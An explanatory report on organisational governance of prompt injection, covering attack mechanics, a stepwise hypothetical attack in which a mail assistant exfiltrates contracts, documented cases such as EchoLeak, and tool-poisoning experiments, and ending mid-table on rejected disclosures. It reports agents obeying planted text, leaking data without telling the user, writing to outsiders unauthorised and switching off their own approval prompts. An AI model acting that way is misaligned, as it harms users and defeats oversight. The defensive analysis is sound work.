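# How organisations govern prompt injection: team responsibilities, pre-launch reviews and handling of outside reports

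## What prompt injection is and why it does not fit ordinary bug handling

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model, an AI system that produces text by continuing the text it receives. The attacker supplies words that the model follows as an instruction, against the wishes of the people who run or use the software. The attacker can type those words to the model, which is direct injection, or plant them in something the system will read later, such as an email or a web page, which is indirect injection. An attacker who uses indirect injection may never have an account on the system.

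The damage from a prompt injection depends on what the software lets the model do. A chatbot that can only answer will give a bad answer. An agent, an AI system that can act through tools, may delete files, run code or send private data to a stranger. No known defence removes the risk, so organisations that connect agents to mailboxes and document stores have to decide who tests for it, who may hold back a launch, who is responsible for the remaining risk, and what to do when an outsider reports a working attack. Ordinary bug handling settles only some of these questions.

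### One stream of text

In a hypothetical case, a company gives its staff a mail assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the company's shared files and can send mail. A model provider supplies the assistant's model as an online service, and the company had no part in training it. The company, as the deployer, wrote the assistant's standing instructions, connected it to the mail and file systems and chose its permissions.

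Suppose an employee asks an AI application which of the morning's messages need a reply. The application combines the company's standing instructions, the employee's question and the text of the messages, and passes them to the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Markers in the sequence label each part as operator instructions, the user's request or material fetched by a tool. Providers train their models to rank these roles, so that a model uses fetched material to answer the question but does not follow instructions in it. But the markers are part of the same sequence as the text they label. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many of the security flaws in such applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

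The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that models are "incapable of considering the source of the tokens". *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggests that models do estimate who is speaking, but largely from style, which the attacker controls. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise which role marker surrounded a passage of neutral web text. The wording was identical under every marker, so the probes could learn only the effect of the marker itself. They then applied the probes to text that sounded like one role but carried the marker of another. In one model, text that sounded like a user but was marked as tool output scored 87.6% user and 9.3% tool. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes found the least role confusion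 and 70% where they found the most.

### An attack on the mail assistant

With that mechanism in view, an indirect injection against the mail assistant could run as follows.

1. The attacker emails an employee in the accounts department. The message looks like a supplier's query about an invoice, and one passage in it reads like a task for the assistant. It carries no malicious attachment, so the company's mail filter lets it through.
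2. Nothing happens until the employee asks the assistant to summarise her unread mail. The software fetches the messages and places the attacker's text in the stream beside her request.
3. The model treats the planted passage as part of its task. It calls the search tool and pulls supplier contracts from the shared files. The employee has the right to open those files, so the file system grants the request.
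4. The model calls the sending tool and mails the contracts to an outside address. Security staff call this step exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it.
5. The employee receives an accurate summary of her mail, with no mention of the search or of the message that went out.

No component malfunctioned. The mail server delivered mail, the file system granted access to an authorised user, and the assistant used tools that the company had given it.

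The firm Aim Security demonstrated a similar attack on a real product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to an organisation's mail and documents. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The attacker sent one email. When the user later asked Copilot about internal matters, it retrieved the email along with internal material and leaked some of that material in its answer. Copilot could not send mail, so the data left in a web request that the user's software made automatically, without a click, while displaying the answer.

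Victims may also find little evidence of an attack afterwards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related demonstration, ShadowLeak, against a ChatGPT research agent connected to Gmail. The outgoing request came from the provider's servers, so the customer's own logs could lack any trace of it.

### Injection and jailbreaks

People often use "prompt injection" for any trick that makes a model misbehave. Willison (2024), who named prompt injection, objects to this and distinguishes it from jailbreaking by target in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. Prompt injection attacks an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking attacks the model's safety training, with a user wording a request so that the model produces content it was trained to refuse.

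The terms remain in dispute. NIST treats jailbreaks and direct prompt injection as two kinds of "direct prompting attack", and accepts that an attacker can inject a jailbreak. In his comment *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Willison criticised an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy for classifying jailbreaks as prompt injection.

For an organisation, the more useful distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection is who gets hurt. A person who jailbreaks the mail assistant wants the result and sees it. In an indirect injection, a third party attacks and, as NIST points out, the harm often falls on the user. The two problems also call for different work. A provider can train a model to refuse dangerous content for every customer at once, but only the deployer knows that its assistant is allowed to read contracts and write to strangers.

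### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. If a web application pastes a visitor's input into a database command, a visitor who types a fragment of database language can change what the command does. Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the input to the database separately so that it cannot interpret the input as an instruction.

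NIST likens the flaw behind prompt injection to the one behind SQL injection, which is a fair description of the flaw. But *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, warns against the comparison. David C, the NCSC technical director who wrote it, thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equivalent of the parameterised query. A database handles commands and data differently, so developers can enforce the separation. Language models have no such separation because they only predict the next token. Detecting injection attempts, training models to favour instructions over fetched data, and marking the data as data are all attempts to add one. He concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised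 queries mitigate SQL injection.

David C proposes to borrow from a different class of flaw, the confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually repair an ordinary one. He calls a language model "inherently confusable", and three pieces of advice follow:

- Owners of the system should treat injection as a residual risk, one that remains after every chosen defence is in place. If the organisation cannot tolerate what remains, this may be the wrong job for a language model.
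- Filters that block known attack phrases deserve suspicion, since an attacker can reword a request without limit.
- Protection should come mainly from ordinary software that constrains what the system can do. While a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

Applying the last rule to the mail assistant would restrict it severely. A stranger may not search the shared files or send mail in an employee's name, so the assistant could not do either while reading a stranger's email. This would stop the attack on the accounts department at its third step, but it would also remove much of what the company bought the assistant for.

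### How far the impossibility argument reaches

The NCSC's case rests on how present models work, and a better model might learn to keep instructions and data apart. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that even perfect separation would not be enough, because some attacks contain no instruction. In its example, an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The request is ordinary, and the danger is that the approval may be false. An agent that ignored every such claim would be less useful, because it would also ignore the true ones.

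The framework comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. Those norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is, and on what authority it moves. An attacker can lie about any of these in a way that would make the action proper if the lie were true.

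If a genuine approval and one invented by an attacker look identical to an agent after it has made every check available to it, the agent must act with the same probability, p, in both situations. It then carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − p. These sum to 1, so at least one of the errors has a probability of one half or more. Retraining the model cannot change this as long as the two situations look the same.

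The theorem is true almost by definition, so its significance depends nearly entirely on the premise that such pairs of situations exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not proved this for every deployment. A trusted check, such as a cryptographic proof of who sent the message, a lookup in the approvals database, or a question to the user, can tell the two situations apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect fully autonomous agents to meet unresolvable cases more and more often, but they argue for this rather than prove it, and they reject the conclusion that defences are futile.

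Their main experiment needs the same care. An automated attacker got an email assistant to send unauthorised mail in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with under 1% for emails that nobody had optimised. The attacker knew the assistant's standing instructions and had up to 45 tries per scenario. Those instructions told the assistant to send mail directly when it judged this appropriate and not to ask the user first, which rules out the simplest check. The figure therefore applies to an assistant that sends mail without asking the user, which a company can choose not to build. In a separate test without an attacker, agents handled email threads that mixed an authorised request with an unauthorised one. One model wrote to outsiders without permission in 65% of cases and another in 34%. After the user stated that external mail needed sign-off, the rates fell to 12% and zero.

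The travel refund also shows a gap in the usual definition, which requires the model to follow the attacker's text as an instruction. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found serious vulnerabilities in several commercial web and coding agents that arise when an agent trusts false data, without any planted command. A company that accepts only reports of "hidden instructions" would reject these findings, although the damage is much the same.

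### What ordinary bug handling assumes

Security teams have a settled routine for handling software flaws, and the EchoLeak case illustrates most of its terms. In January 2025 Aim Security built a proof of concept, a harmless demonstration that the attack works, and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reporting a flaw privately and publishing it later by agreement is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Many organisations invite such reports through a vulnerability disclosure programme, which sets out the rules and the channel. A programme that pays is called a bug bounty, and its safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. The receiving team then performs triage, which means checking that the report is real, rating its severity and identifying who must act. Microsoft deployed its fix, or patch, on its own servers in May, so customers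 had nothing to install. On 11 June it published an advisory, a public notice of the flaw, under the CVE identifier CVE-2025-32711, the flaw's number in a public catalogue of specific vulnerabilities. Microsoft reported no sign that anyone had used the attack against customers.

EchoLeak fitted the routine fairly well. Many prompt injections fit it badly, for three reasons.

**An attack works only some of the time.** Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same email may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which attacks succeeded against all 13 models, but in only 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. Those rates cover both skilled and clumsy attacks, so they do not give the odds for any single email. An attack that works one time in fifty has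 about a 36% chance of failing in all of fifty trials, so a reviewer who cannot reproduce a report has not refuted it. For the same reason, a retest after a fix can miss an attack that still works.

**There is often no discrete patch.** A programmer can fix an ordinary bug by editing the faulty lines, but a model has no such lines to edit. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences mostly teach models to recognise known attacks, so attacks with new wording can still succeed. Organisations usually have to repair the software around the model instead. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes a flaw in GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773, in which injected text led the assistant to change its own settings so that it no longer asked the user before acting. Under Microsoft's August 2025 patch, the user has to make that change. The patch blocked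 one consequence of injection, but planted text could presumably still steer the model in other ways.

The weakness may lie in a supplier's model. Many applications run on a few models, and NIST warns that a model's vulnerabilities can reach a wide range of the products built on it. Changing supplier may not help much, since Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that carried over between models from different companies. A company whose mail assistant runs on a rented model cannot retrain that model, and the provider may not know that the company has let the model read contracts and write to outside addresses.

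## Dividing the work between the security team and the AI product team

A company that rents the model for its mail assistant still controls the assistant's other parts, and two teams could look after those parts. The product team builds the assistant and wants staff to find it useful. The security team protects all of the company's systems, and the assistant is one of many.

Neither the security team nor the AI product team knows enough to do the job alone. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM (2026) describe two penetration tests, or authorised attempts to break into a system, that they ran on proprietary agent products in 2025. One product read bug reports in software projects and proposed repairs. By planting text in a bug report, the testers took control of the machine that hosted the agent, from which they could reach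 the code of other projects that used the product. Afterwards, the testers asked the developers which protections they had relied on.

The developers had relied on the user's approval, reasoning that a user who tagged a bug report for the agent was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But an attacker could hide the planted text from the user while the agent still read it. The developers had also restricted the agent to a list of permitted commands, drawn from those it often used in benchmark tests, but some of these had little-known features that could start other programs. Finally, they trusted the company's cloud infrastructure, which already hosted ordinary applications and had its own monitoring. The monitoring raised no alarm because the agent's activity came from a trusted internal service.

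A security engineer would probably have questioned the consent argument and the command list. The monitoring's failure to raise an alert is harder to blame on the developers, since monitoring is usually the security team's job. The people who designed the monitoring had planned for outsiders breaking in, and nobody had told them about an application that writes its own commands.

### The tasks to assign

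Eight tasks cover the company's side of the problem.

1. Keeping the inventory means recording which AI systems the company runs and, for each one, its model, its data and its tools. For the mail assistant, the most important entry is that it can send mail to outside addresses.
2. Modelling threats means working out who might attack, where their text would enter and what they could gain. The IBM testers, for example, considered separately a person who could only file a bug report and a person who could also change the project's code.
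3. Maintaining the attack set means collecting injection attempts and adding new ones as they appear. Old ones stay in, because an attack that failed against last month's version may work against this month's.
4. Running tests means trying those attacks, and fresh ones, on the assistant with its real tools and permissions.
5. Changing prompts and permissions means editing the standing instructions, connecting tools and widening or narrowing access. Small edits matter. A single statement about sign-off sharply reduced unauthorised mail in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, so deleting one could presumably do the reverse.
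6. Monitoring means recording every tool the assistant calls and reacting to suspicious calls.
7. Accepting the residual risk means deciding, with the test results in hand, that the remaining danger is worth bearing.
8. Answering outside reports means replying to the researcher and seeing the report through triage to a repair.

Several people can share the work on any of these tasks, but one person per task has to answer for the result. Project managers call that person "accountable" and the people who do the work "responsible". If two people are accountable for monitoring, each can reasonably assume that the other is reading the logs.

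Monitoring seems to be the weakest area. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report*, a survey of 1,253 cybersecurity professionals published by the security vendor Netskope, found that 91% of organisations learned what an agent had done only after it had acted. At 40% of organisations, agents could write to email. Eykholt and colleagues report that the products they tested did not always log the agent's internal steps, which makes it hard to find out later why an agent misbehaved.

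### Who does the work now

Security teams lead the protection of AI in 53% of organisations, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025). The Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 300 IT and security professionals online in the summer of 2025. Google commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. Even if the 300 had been a random sample, the margin of error would be nearly six points, so the true share could be below half. "Leading" is also vague. A security team might lead by writing the policy while the product team makes every decision that affects the assistant's exposure to prompt injection.

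*AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) presents a survey of 113 chief information security officers (CISOs) by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search. IANS says that many companies deployed AI tools first and asked for policies and controls later, which left security teams responsible for decisions they had not made. The security firm Proofpoint sums up its findings on ownership in *The State of AI Security 2025* (2025) with the heading "CIOs control decisions while CISOs rank fourth". Chief information officers (CIOs) run a company's IT and normally answer for whether it works, what it costs and how safe it is.

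HiddenLayer (2026), a company that sells AI security products, reports that 73% of organisations have internal conflict over who owns AI security controls. It surveyed 250 IT and security leaders, but its announcement does not give the wording of the question or explain how respondents were recruited. A year earlier, HiddenLayer reported that 76% had "ongoing internal debate" about which teams should control AI security. Debate is milder than conflict, so the lower figure does not show that matters have improved. The Cloud Security Alliance also reports a figure of 73%, but for respondents who were neutral or lacked confidence in their organisation's ability to carry out a security strategy.

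All four surveys whose respondents are known, those of the Alliance, IANS, HiddenLayer and Cybersecurity Insiders, drew on people in IT or security. A product manager might describe the same company quite differently. The Alliance found that organisations with comprehensive AI policies were more likely to be early adopters of agents (46%) than those with partial guidelines (25%) or policies still in development (12%). Its headline claim is that good governance helps adoption, but the influence may also run the other way, because a company that already runs agents has more reason to write a policy.

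*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) describes what happens when a tester's findings threaten a launch, which none of the surveys above do. It is based on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming for generative AI or worked closely with it. A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and the interviewees called the defenders the blue team. Their employers included technology companies, universities and firms that sell testing. The study is limited as evidence on prompt injection because most of the interviewees tested for harmful content, more than half had under a year's experience, and the researchers found some of them through earlier interviewees.

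### Security owns everything

A company can give all eight tasks to its security team. This makes the most sense where skills are scarce. The security team already has staff who think like attackers, a channel for reports and people who watch logs at night. It also has no launch date to meet, so it can be frank about what it finds.

The arrangement fails when security answers for a system it does not control. Suppose the product team gives the mail assistant a tool for booking meetings with outside guests. An invitation can carry text to any address, so the tool creates a new way for data to leave the company. The product team sees it as a calendar feature and does not tell security, which learns of it at the next test or from a researcher. This fits IANS's account of having responsibility without making the decisions.

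Over time, the product team may also stop thinking about attacks because security is somebody else's job. Eykholt and colleagues observe that AI developers often leave security to the model, through vaguely worded prompts, or to end users who cannot judge the risk. Their second test was of a platform on which customers built their own agents. Its developers had imposed few restrictions because they assumed that customers would add safeguards before deploying an agent.

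The Cloud Security Alliance's 53% figure is a rough upper bound on how common this arrangement is, because a security team that leads protection may still leave several tasks to others. A company that followed the arrangement literally would have to let its security engineers edit the assistant's prompts, which they would do badly.

### The product team tests and security audits

Under this arrangement, the product team does the daily work, and the security team sets the rules and periodically checks compliance. Because product engineers make the changes, they can run the attack set on each one. The approach also scales to a company with dozens of AI systems and a handful of security specialists.

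Microsoft has published much of this structure. Its Responsible AI Standard explains how engineering teams should build the company's principles into development, and responsibility for it runs from the chief executive down through senior leaders. An Office of Responsible AI provides policy and legal expertise. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an account of its internal AI projects, describes the office working closely with product, engineering and security teams. Like the mail assistant, these projects are tools that a company builds for its own use, so they are a closer comparison than a new model would be.

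Testing one's own product is uncomfortable, though. Ren and colleagues interviewed an engineer at a smaller firm who doubled as a red teamer on an app that lets people try on clothes and make-up virtually. Early test results fell short of what Apple required for its App Store, which put the team under a lot of pressure. There was a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. Apple's requirement probably helped the testers, because the director could not lower it. A company that builds a mail assistant for its own staff has no outside body setting such a requirement.

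Audits have their own weakness, because teams learn to pass them. An engineer at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that her firm did not want to be the least compliant in AI safety, so it aimed to be the second least. At a social media company, four testers divided a list of banned keywords among themselves and discussed only the words on it. If the auditor of a prompt injection programme checks only whether the team ran the standard attack set, the team could keep passing while the set goes out of date.

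### A dedicated AI red team

A central team of specialists can attack every important AI system the company builds. Its members see many products, which is useful because attack strategies carry over between models, as Dziemian and colleagues found. They are also freer to deliver bad news if they report to someone other than the product's manager.

Microsoft has a central AI Red Team that is "independent of Microsoft product-building teams", according to Futurum Group's *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, an analyst's summary. DIGIT reported that the team carried out 67 operations in 2024, including one on every major model that Microsoft added to its Azure OpenAI service. That is a little over one a week, at a company that puts AI assistants into most of its products. Even a well-funded central team therefore has to choose what to test, and an internal mail assistant could wait a long time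 to be tested.

Microsoft divides the work partly by turning its specialists' discoveries into something other engineers can use. IT Brief Australia described RAMPART, one of the company's 2026 tools, as converting red-team findings into repeatable tests. These tests cover known prompt injection attacks well but new ones poorly. Specialists no longer have to repeat old attacks, though the company still needs them to invent new ones.

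A red team's formal independence may mean little in practice. Eleven of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it came just before release. By then a serious finding means expensive rework. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that "we needed to let the blue team win" to avoid trouble later. Another tested a weather prediction system and found that his team could get into the back end and pause the sensors that fed the AI. The defenders could not repair the flaw, and the leadership, which had earlier been amused by the testers' fake weather disasters, ordered the testers to stop.

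Both men worked for outside firms that sell red teaming, but this did not protect the findings, presumably because the client was paying. Testers were also at a disadvantage when they were few or junior. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team was made up of four part-time interns.

Companies that want a specialist team still have to decide who belongs on it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues for including people from several functions, because technical staff are best placed to probe the model but other failures come from development processes, incentives and the setting in which people use the product. For the mail assistant, someone from accounts should join the exercise for a day, because they know what a normal supplier query looks like and what a competitor would pay for the contracts.

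Dedicated AI security teams may soon be common. In a survey that Microsoft published, 45% of respondents had one and another 35% planned one. These teams can have much wider duties than attacking products, so the figures do not show how many companies have a red team.

### Security engineers inside the AI team

The last arrangement places a security engineer in the product team from the start, so that security concerns are raised early. An engineer who attends the design meeting can ask why the assistant needs to search all the shared files while it reads a stranger's email. At that stage, changing the design takes an afternoon. Ren and colleagues similarly recommend testing throughout development, so that a company gets the findings before it has spent its money on the design.

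However, working closely with a product team narrows the range of attacks that testers consider. One researcher said in an interview that red teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for bugs along that path, "getting into their defense trap". The researcher was describing model training, but the same could easily happen to an engineer who helped design the mail assistant's permissions. If she concluded in March that the sending tool was safe, she is a poor choice to attack it in June. She may also become more loyal to the product team, particularly if the product manager writes her annual review.

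Evidence on this arrangement is thinner than on the others. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI comes close to it, but its staff advise the product teams from outside. Few companies have enough engineers who understand both agents and attacks to give one to each team. Eykholt and colleagues doubt that training ordinary developers can make up the shortage, because the ways to attack an agent now go beyond what typical developers know. They would rather give developers ready-made protections, such as a hardened sandbox (an isolated space for running code) that a program can use with a simple call. For email, the security team could build one sending service that refuses unknown addresses unless the user confirms, and every product team would have to use it.

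### A responsibility table for the mail assistant

Each arrangement fails where it gives a task to people who lack the knowledge or the freedom to do it properly. Combining the arrangements avoids most of these failures. The company in the example has a security team but no AI red team. The assistant's product manager leads the engineers who built it. The head of security leads the security team, in which a security architect reviews designs, a test lead runs the attacks, a response lead handles reports of flaws and an operations lead watches the logs. The chief operating officer (COO) asked for the assistant and runs the departments that use it.

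| Task | Accountable | Who does the work | Who else has a say |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping the inventory entry | Product manager | Product engineers | Security architect compares the entry with the permissions in the mail and file systems |
| Modelling threats | Security architect | Security architect with product engineers | Accounts staff, who know the mail and the contracts |
| Maintaining the attack set | Test lead | Testers | Response lead, who adds attacks from outside reports |
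| Running tests | Test lead | Product engineers on every change; testers before launch and after major changes | Product manager, on timing only |
| Changing prompts and permissions | Product manager | Product engineers | Security architect, who must agree to any new tool or wider access |
| Monitoring | Operations lead | Security analysts | Product engineers, who make the assistant log its tool calls |
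| Accepting residual risk | COO | Product manager writes the case for launch; test lead writes the test report | Head of security, who recommends for or against |
| Answering outside reports | Response lead | Response staff, with product engineers for the repair | Product manager, and the model provider where the fault lies in the model |

The duties of the model provider depend on the contract, so the table names the provider only where the company has to consult it.

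The product manager is responsible for changes to prompts and permissions, even though a change can do a lot of damage, because her team will make small edits every week. If security had to review each one, either the product would stall or the engineers would learn to avoid asking. The table separates two kinds of change. The engineers can edit the assistant's wording once they have rerun the attack set and the results are no worse. A new tool, a new source of data or a wider permission needs the architect's agreement, because these set the limit on what a successful attacker can do.

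The testing is split between engineers, who run the known attacks automatically, and testers, who try to invent new ones. The testers should also keep some attacks secret, because a team that can see the whole set may build an assistant that resists little beyond those attacks.

### Who may block a launch

The product manager should not have the final say, because she has promised a launch date. The test lead knows the attacks best but usually lacks the rank to resist pressure from a director, as the experience of the junior testers in Ren and colleagues' paper suggests. The remaining candidates are the head of security and the COO.

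If the head of security has an absolute veto, a hurried executive cannot ignore the test report, but the head of security can justify refusing forever. No test will show that the risk is zero, and the head of security takes the blame for a leak while gaining nothing from faster mail. If the head of security refuses, employees who want the help will find it elsewhere. In HiddenLayer's 2026 survey, 76% of organisations called shadow AI (AI tools that staff use without approval) a definite or probable problem. An accounts clerk who connects her mailbox to an unapproved assistant is worse off than one who uses the tested version.

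A better rule is that the head of security may block the launch and only the COO may overrule the block, in writing, with reasons. The chief executive receives a list of these overrides. Requiring written reasons changes the incentives, although it is fair to object that a veto someone can overrule is only advice. An executive who has to sign a page admitting that a stranger obtained supplier contracts in testing will want to know what a fix would cost, and a third override in a year will be hard to explain. The test lead also needs the right to send her report to the COO unedited. Otherwise the weather system's leadership could do here what it did there, and nobody above it would know.

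Ren and colleagues did not compare companies with and without such a rule. The case for it rests on what happened to testers who had no protection, and on reasoning about motives.

Stopping the assistant after launch calls for a different rule. The operations lead should be able to switch off the sending tool at once, without asking anyone, and explain afterwards. If she switches it off unnecessarily, employees send their own mail for a few hours, whereas if she waits for a meeting during a real attack, the contracts will have been sent out and can't be recovered.

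### Why the tester should not own the risk

Letting the test lead accept the residual risk undermines the testing, even though she understands that risk better than anyone. Every successful attack she finds would add to her burden, while an attack she does not look for would cause her no trouble until somebody else finds it. She might also reject everything, since that is the safest course for a person who will take the blame. Either way, the COO could no longer tell from her report how dangerous the assistant is.

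She also lacks half the information needed to accept the risk, which means weighing the chance of losing supplier contracts against the hours that the assistant saves. She has no authority over the contracts or the hours, and she cannot pay for a remedy. The COO can delay the launch, drop the sending tool for the accounts department, or fund a confirmation step. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* makes the compatible point that organisations need not address every risk that a red team identifies but gain a great deal from knowing about them. Somebody then has to choose which risks to leave, and it should not be the person who gets credit or blame for finding them.

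The strongest objection is that the COO may sign without understanding the risk. Executives often do this with technical risks, and a success rate of 2% means little to someone who has never seen an attack. The test lead can demonstrate one by sending him a single email, asking him to request a summary of his own inbox, and letting him watch a harmless test file leave the company. Her written report should state the consequence in his terms before it gives the rate, for example "an outsider with one employee's address can obtain our supplier prices".

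The head of security is a poor risk owner for a different reason. He would again be answering for a product that someone else decided to have, which is the position IANS describes. If the COO wants the assistant, the COO should answer for it.

A small company may have two people in IT and nobody to spare for a separate test team. It can drop most of the table but keep testing separate from accepting the risk. One of the two might build the assistant while the other attacks it, and the managing director would accept the remaining risk. If the company pays an outside firm to do the testing, the contract should require the firm to send its report straight to the managing director, and the person who built the assistant should not be able to end the test early.

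## Dividing responsibility between an organisation and its AI suppliers

A COO who accepts the mail assistant's residual risk is answering partly for other companies' work. The company rents the model. It might also buy the tool that the assistant uses to book meetings with outside guests from a supplier that runs it on its own server. The engineers connect to that server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools and data. They build the assistant with an agent framework, a free code library that passes text and tool calls between the model and everything else. If the assistant leaks supplier contracts to a stranger while making a booking, the company, the model provider, the booking tool's supplier and the framework's developers could each blame another.

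### What each party can do

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, treats agent security as a shared responsibility in its June 2026 brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. Applied to the mail assistant, its division of the work would be roughly as follows.

| Party | What it can do about injection | What it cannot do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Train the model to rank the company's instructions above fetched text; run classifiers that flag attacks | Decide which files and tools the company connects |
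| Framework maintainers | Write code that checks tool descriptions, logs calls and pauses for approval | Make the model ignore planted text |
| Booking supplier | Secure its server; screen what guests type into a booking | Limit the assistant's other tools |
| The company, as deployer | Restrict files, tools and outgoing addresses; isolate the agent; watch its behaviour | Retrain the model or inspect the supplier's server |
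| Employee, as user | Choose what access to grant; check an action before approving it | See text that the screen does not show |

Like the NCSC, the Forum prefers limits outside the model to relying on detection alone. It points out that an attacker can steal mail this way only if the agent reads mail from strangers, can access private messages and can send mail out, so a deployer can stop the theft by allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients. The mail assistant has all three abilities, and none of the outside parties in the table can remove any of them.

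The Forum says less about frameworks and tools. It assigns specific tasks to developers, deployers and users, but describes tool and harness providers only as the companies that supply those things. A harness is the software that turns a model into an agent, and a framework is a kit for building one. The Forum later calls the harness a natural control point for monitoring and enforcement, but doesn't settle who should build the controls. It also warns that users may click through approval requests without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight.

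### An attack through a tool's description

When the assistant connects to the booking server, it requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the input format it expects. The framework adds the description to the model's input to guide when the model uses the tool. The employee may never see it. A dishonest supplier, or an attacker who had broken into an honest supplier's server, could write a description that tells the model to include private mail in every booking. Researchers call this tool poisoning. In a variant called a rug-pull, the server shows a harmless description until the customer approves the tool, then changes it.

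In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), of the software company Dynatrace, tested whether frameworks do anything to stop tool poisoning. They ran 45 attacks against 18 models in 12 set-ups, a total of 9,720 combinations. In each run, the agent connected to a legitimate server with tools for handling files and making web requests, and to a second server that supplied the poisoned tool. A shared folder held a planted secret, and the user's request was harmless. Excluding errors and unsupported combinations, the attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 runs, or 22.9%.

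Earlier tests of tool poisoning counted an attack as successful if the model produced the call the attacker wanted. Shaikh and Montaruli wanted evidence that the call had been sent, so they used two checks, either of which was enough to count as a success. One searched the agent's sent calls for the attacker's address, the planted secret or a read of the planted file. The other searched the log of a "canary" server, which stood in for the attacker's machine, for a request made during the run.

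In 255 of the successful runs, 2.8% of all runs, the secret reached the canary server. In another 487, the agent contacted the canary without delivering the secret. In the remaining 1,371, the agent acted on the poisoned text but nothing reached the canary. Most of these were calls to tools on the malicious server, which recorded the call and returned a dummy answer. A real attacker would own that server and receive whatever the model had put in the call, so 2.8% probably understates the leaks. But 290 successes were only reads of the planted file, so the overall success rate of 22.9% overstates them.

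The counting itself looks reliable. Shaikh and Montaruli re-read 1,259 transcripts by hand, and a second run of the whole experiment gave an overall rate within 0.1 percentage points of the first. But about one in fifteen individual results changed between the runs.

### Frameworks made little difference and models a great deal

Shaikh and Montaruli call nine of the 12 set-ups core frameworks, and attacks on these nine had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. One of the nine was a direct connection to OpenAI's interface with no framework, where the rate was 25.3%, so the other eight were about as safe as using no framework. The researchers also read the source code and found that none of the frameworks inspected tool descriptions or was designed to resist poisoning.

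Two frameworks did better by accident. Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to register two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 attacks that copied the name of a legitimate tool. AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing call, although the model still generated the request. A third, smolagents, did worse (34.4%), which the researchers attribute to it presenting tools to the model as program code.

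The test set-up weakens the claim that the rest gave no protection. For five frameworks, including LangChain, the researchers merged the two servers' tool lists themselves and kept the malicious tool when names clashed, because the connecting code would otherwise have failed or dropped one of the two tools. An ordinary installation of those five might have blocked some attacks by accident, as Pydantic AI did. Although the averages were similar, results for particular models differed, with the success rate against Llama 4 Maverick varying by 36.5 points across the nine core set-ups.

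The attack success rate ranged from 0.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Newer models were not reliably safer. Anthropic's recent models resisted better than its older ones, but the rate for Mistral Large 3 was 43.7%, against 21.6% for Mistral Large 2. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model described the text as a prompt injection but still made the call.

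These figures are not a reliable estimate of how often attacks would succeed against a buyer's own product. Shaikh and Montaruli used the same published attack techniques on every model, so a low score may partly reflect a model's having been trained on those attacks. They did not adapt attacks to models that resisted them, whereas Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's automated attacker did. They also did not measure how well the agents did ordinary tasks, so a model that handled tools badly could look resistant. They tested single requests rather than long conversations, and covered 12 set-ups out of roughly 50 frameworks that support MCP.

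### Five reports and five rejections

Shaikh and Montaruli privately reported five findings to four organisations before publishing. All five were turned down.

| Recipient | Finding | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The MCP project, for its software kit | Rug-pulls | The protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls" |
| LangChain, first report | Tool data passed on without a check of its authenticity | The library should pass on exactly what the server supplies: "This is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation" |
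| LangChain, second report | A function that silently skips input checks for all MCP tools | The function is "functioning as intended" |
| Microsoft, for its AutoGen framework | A server that changes a tool's input form | The attacker must already control the server, and AutoGen "explicitly documents MCP servers as trusted" |
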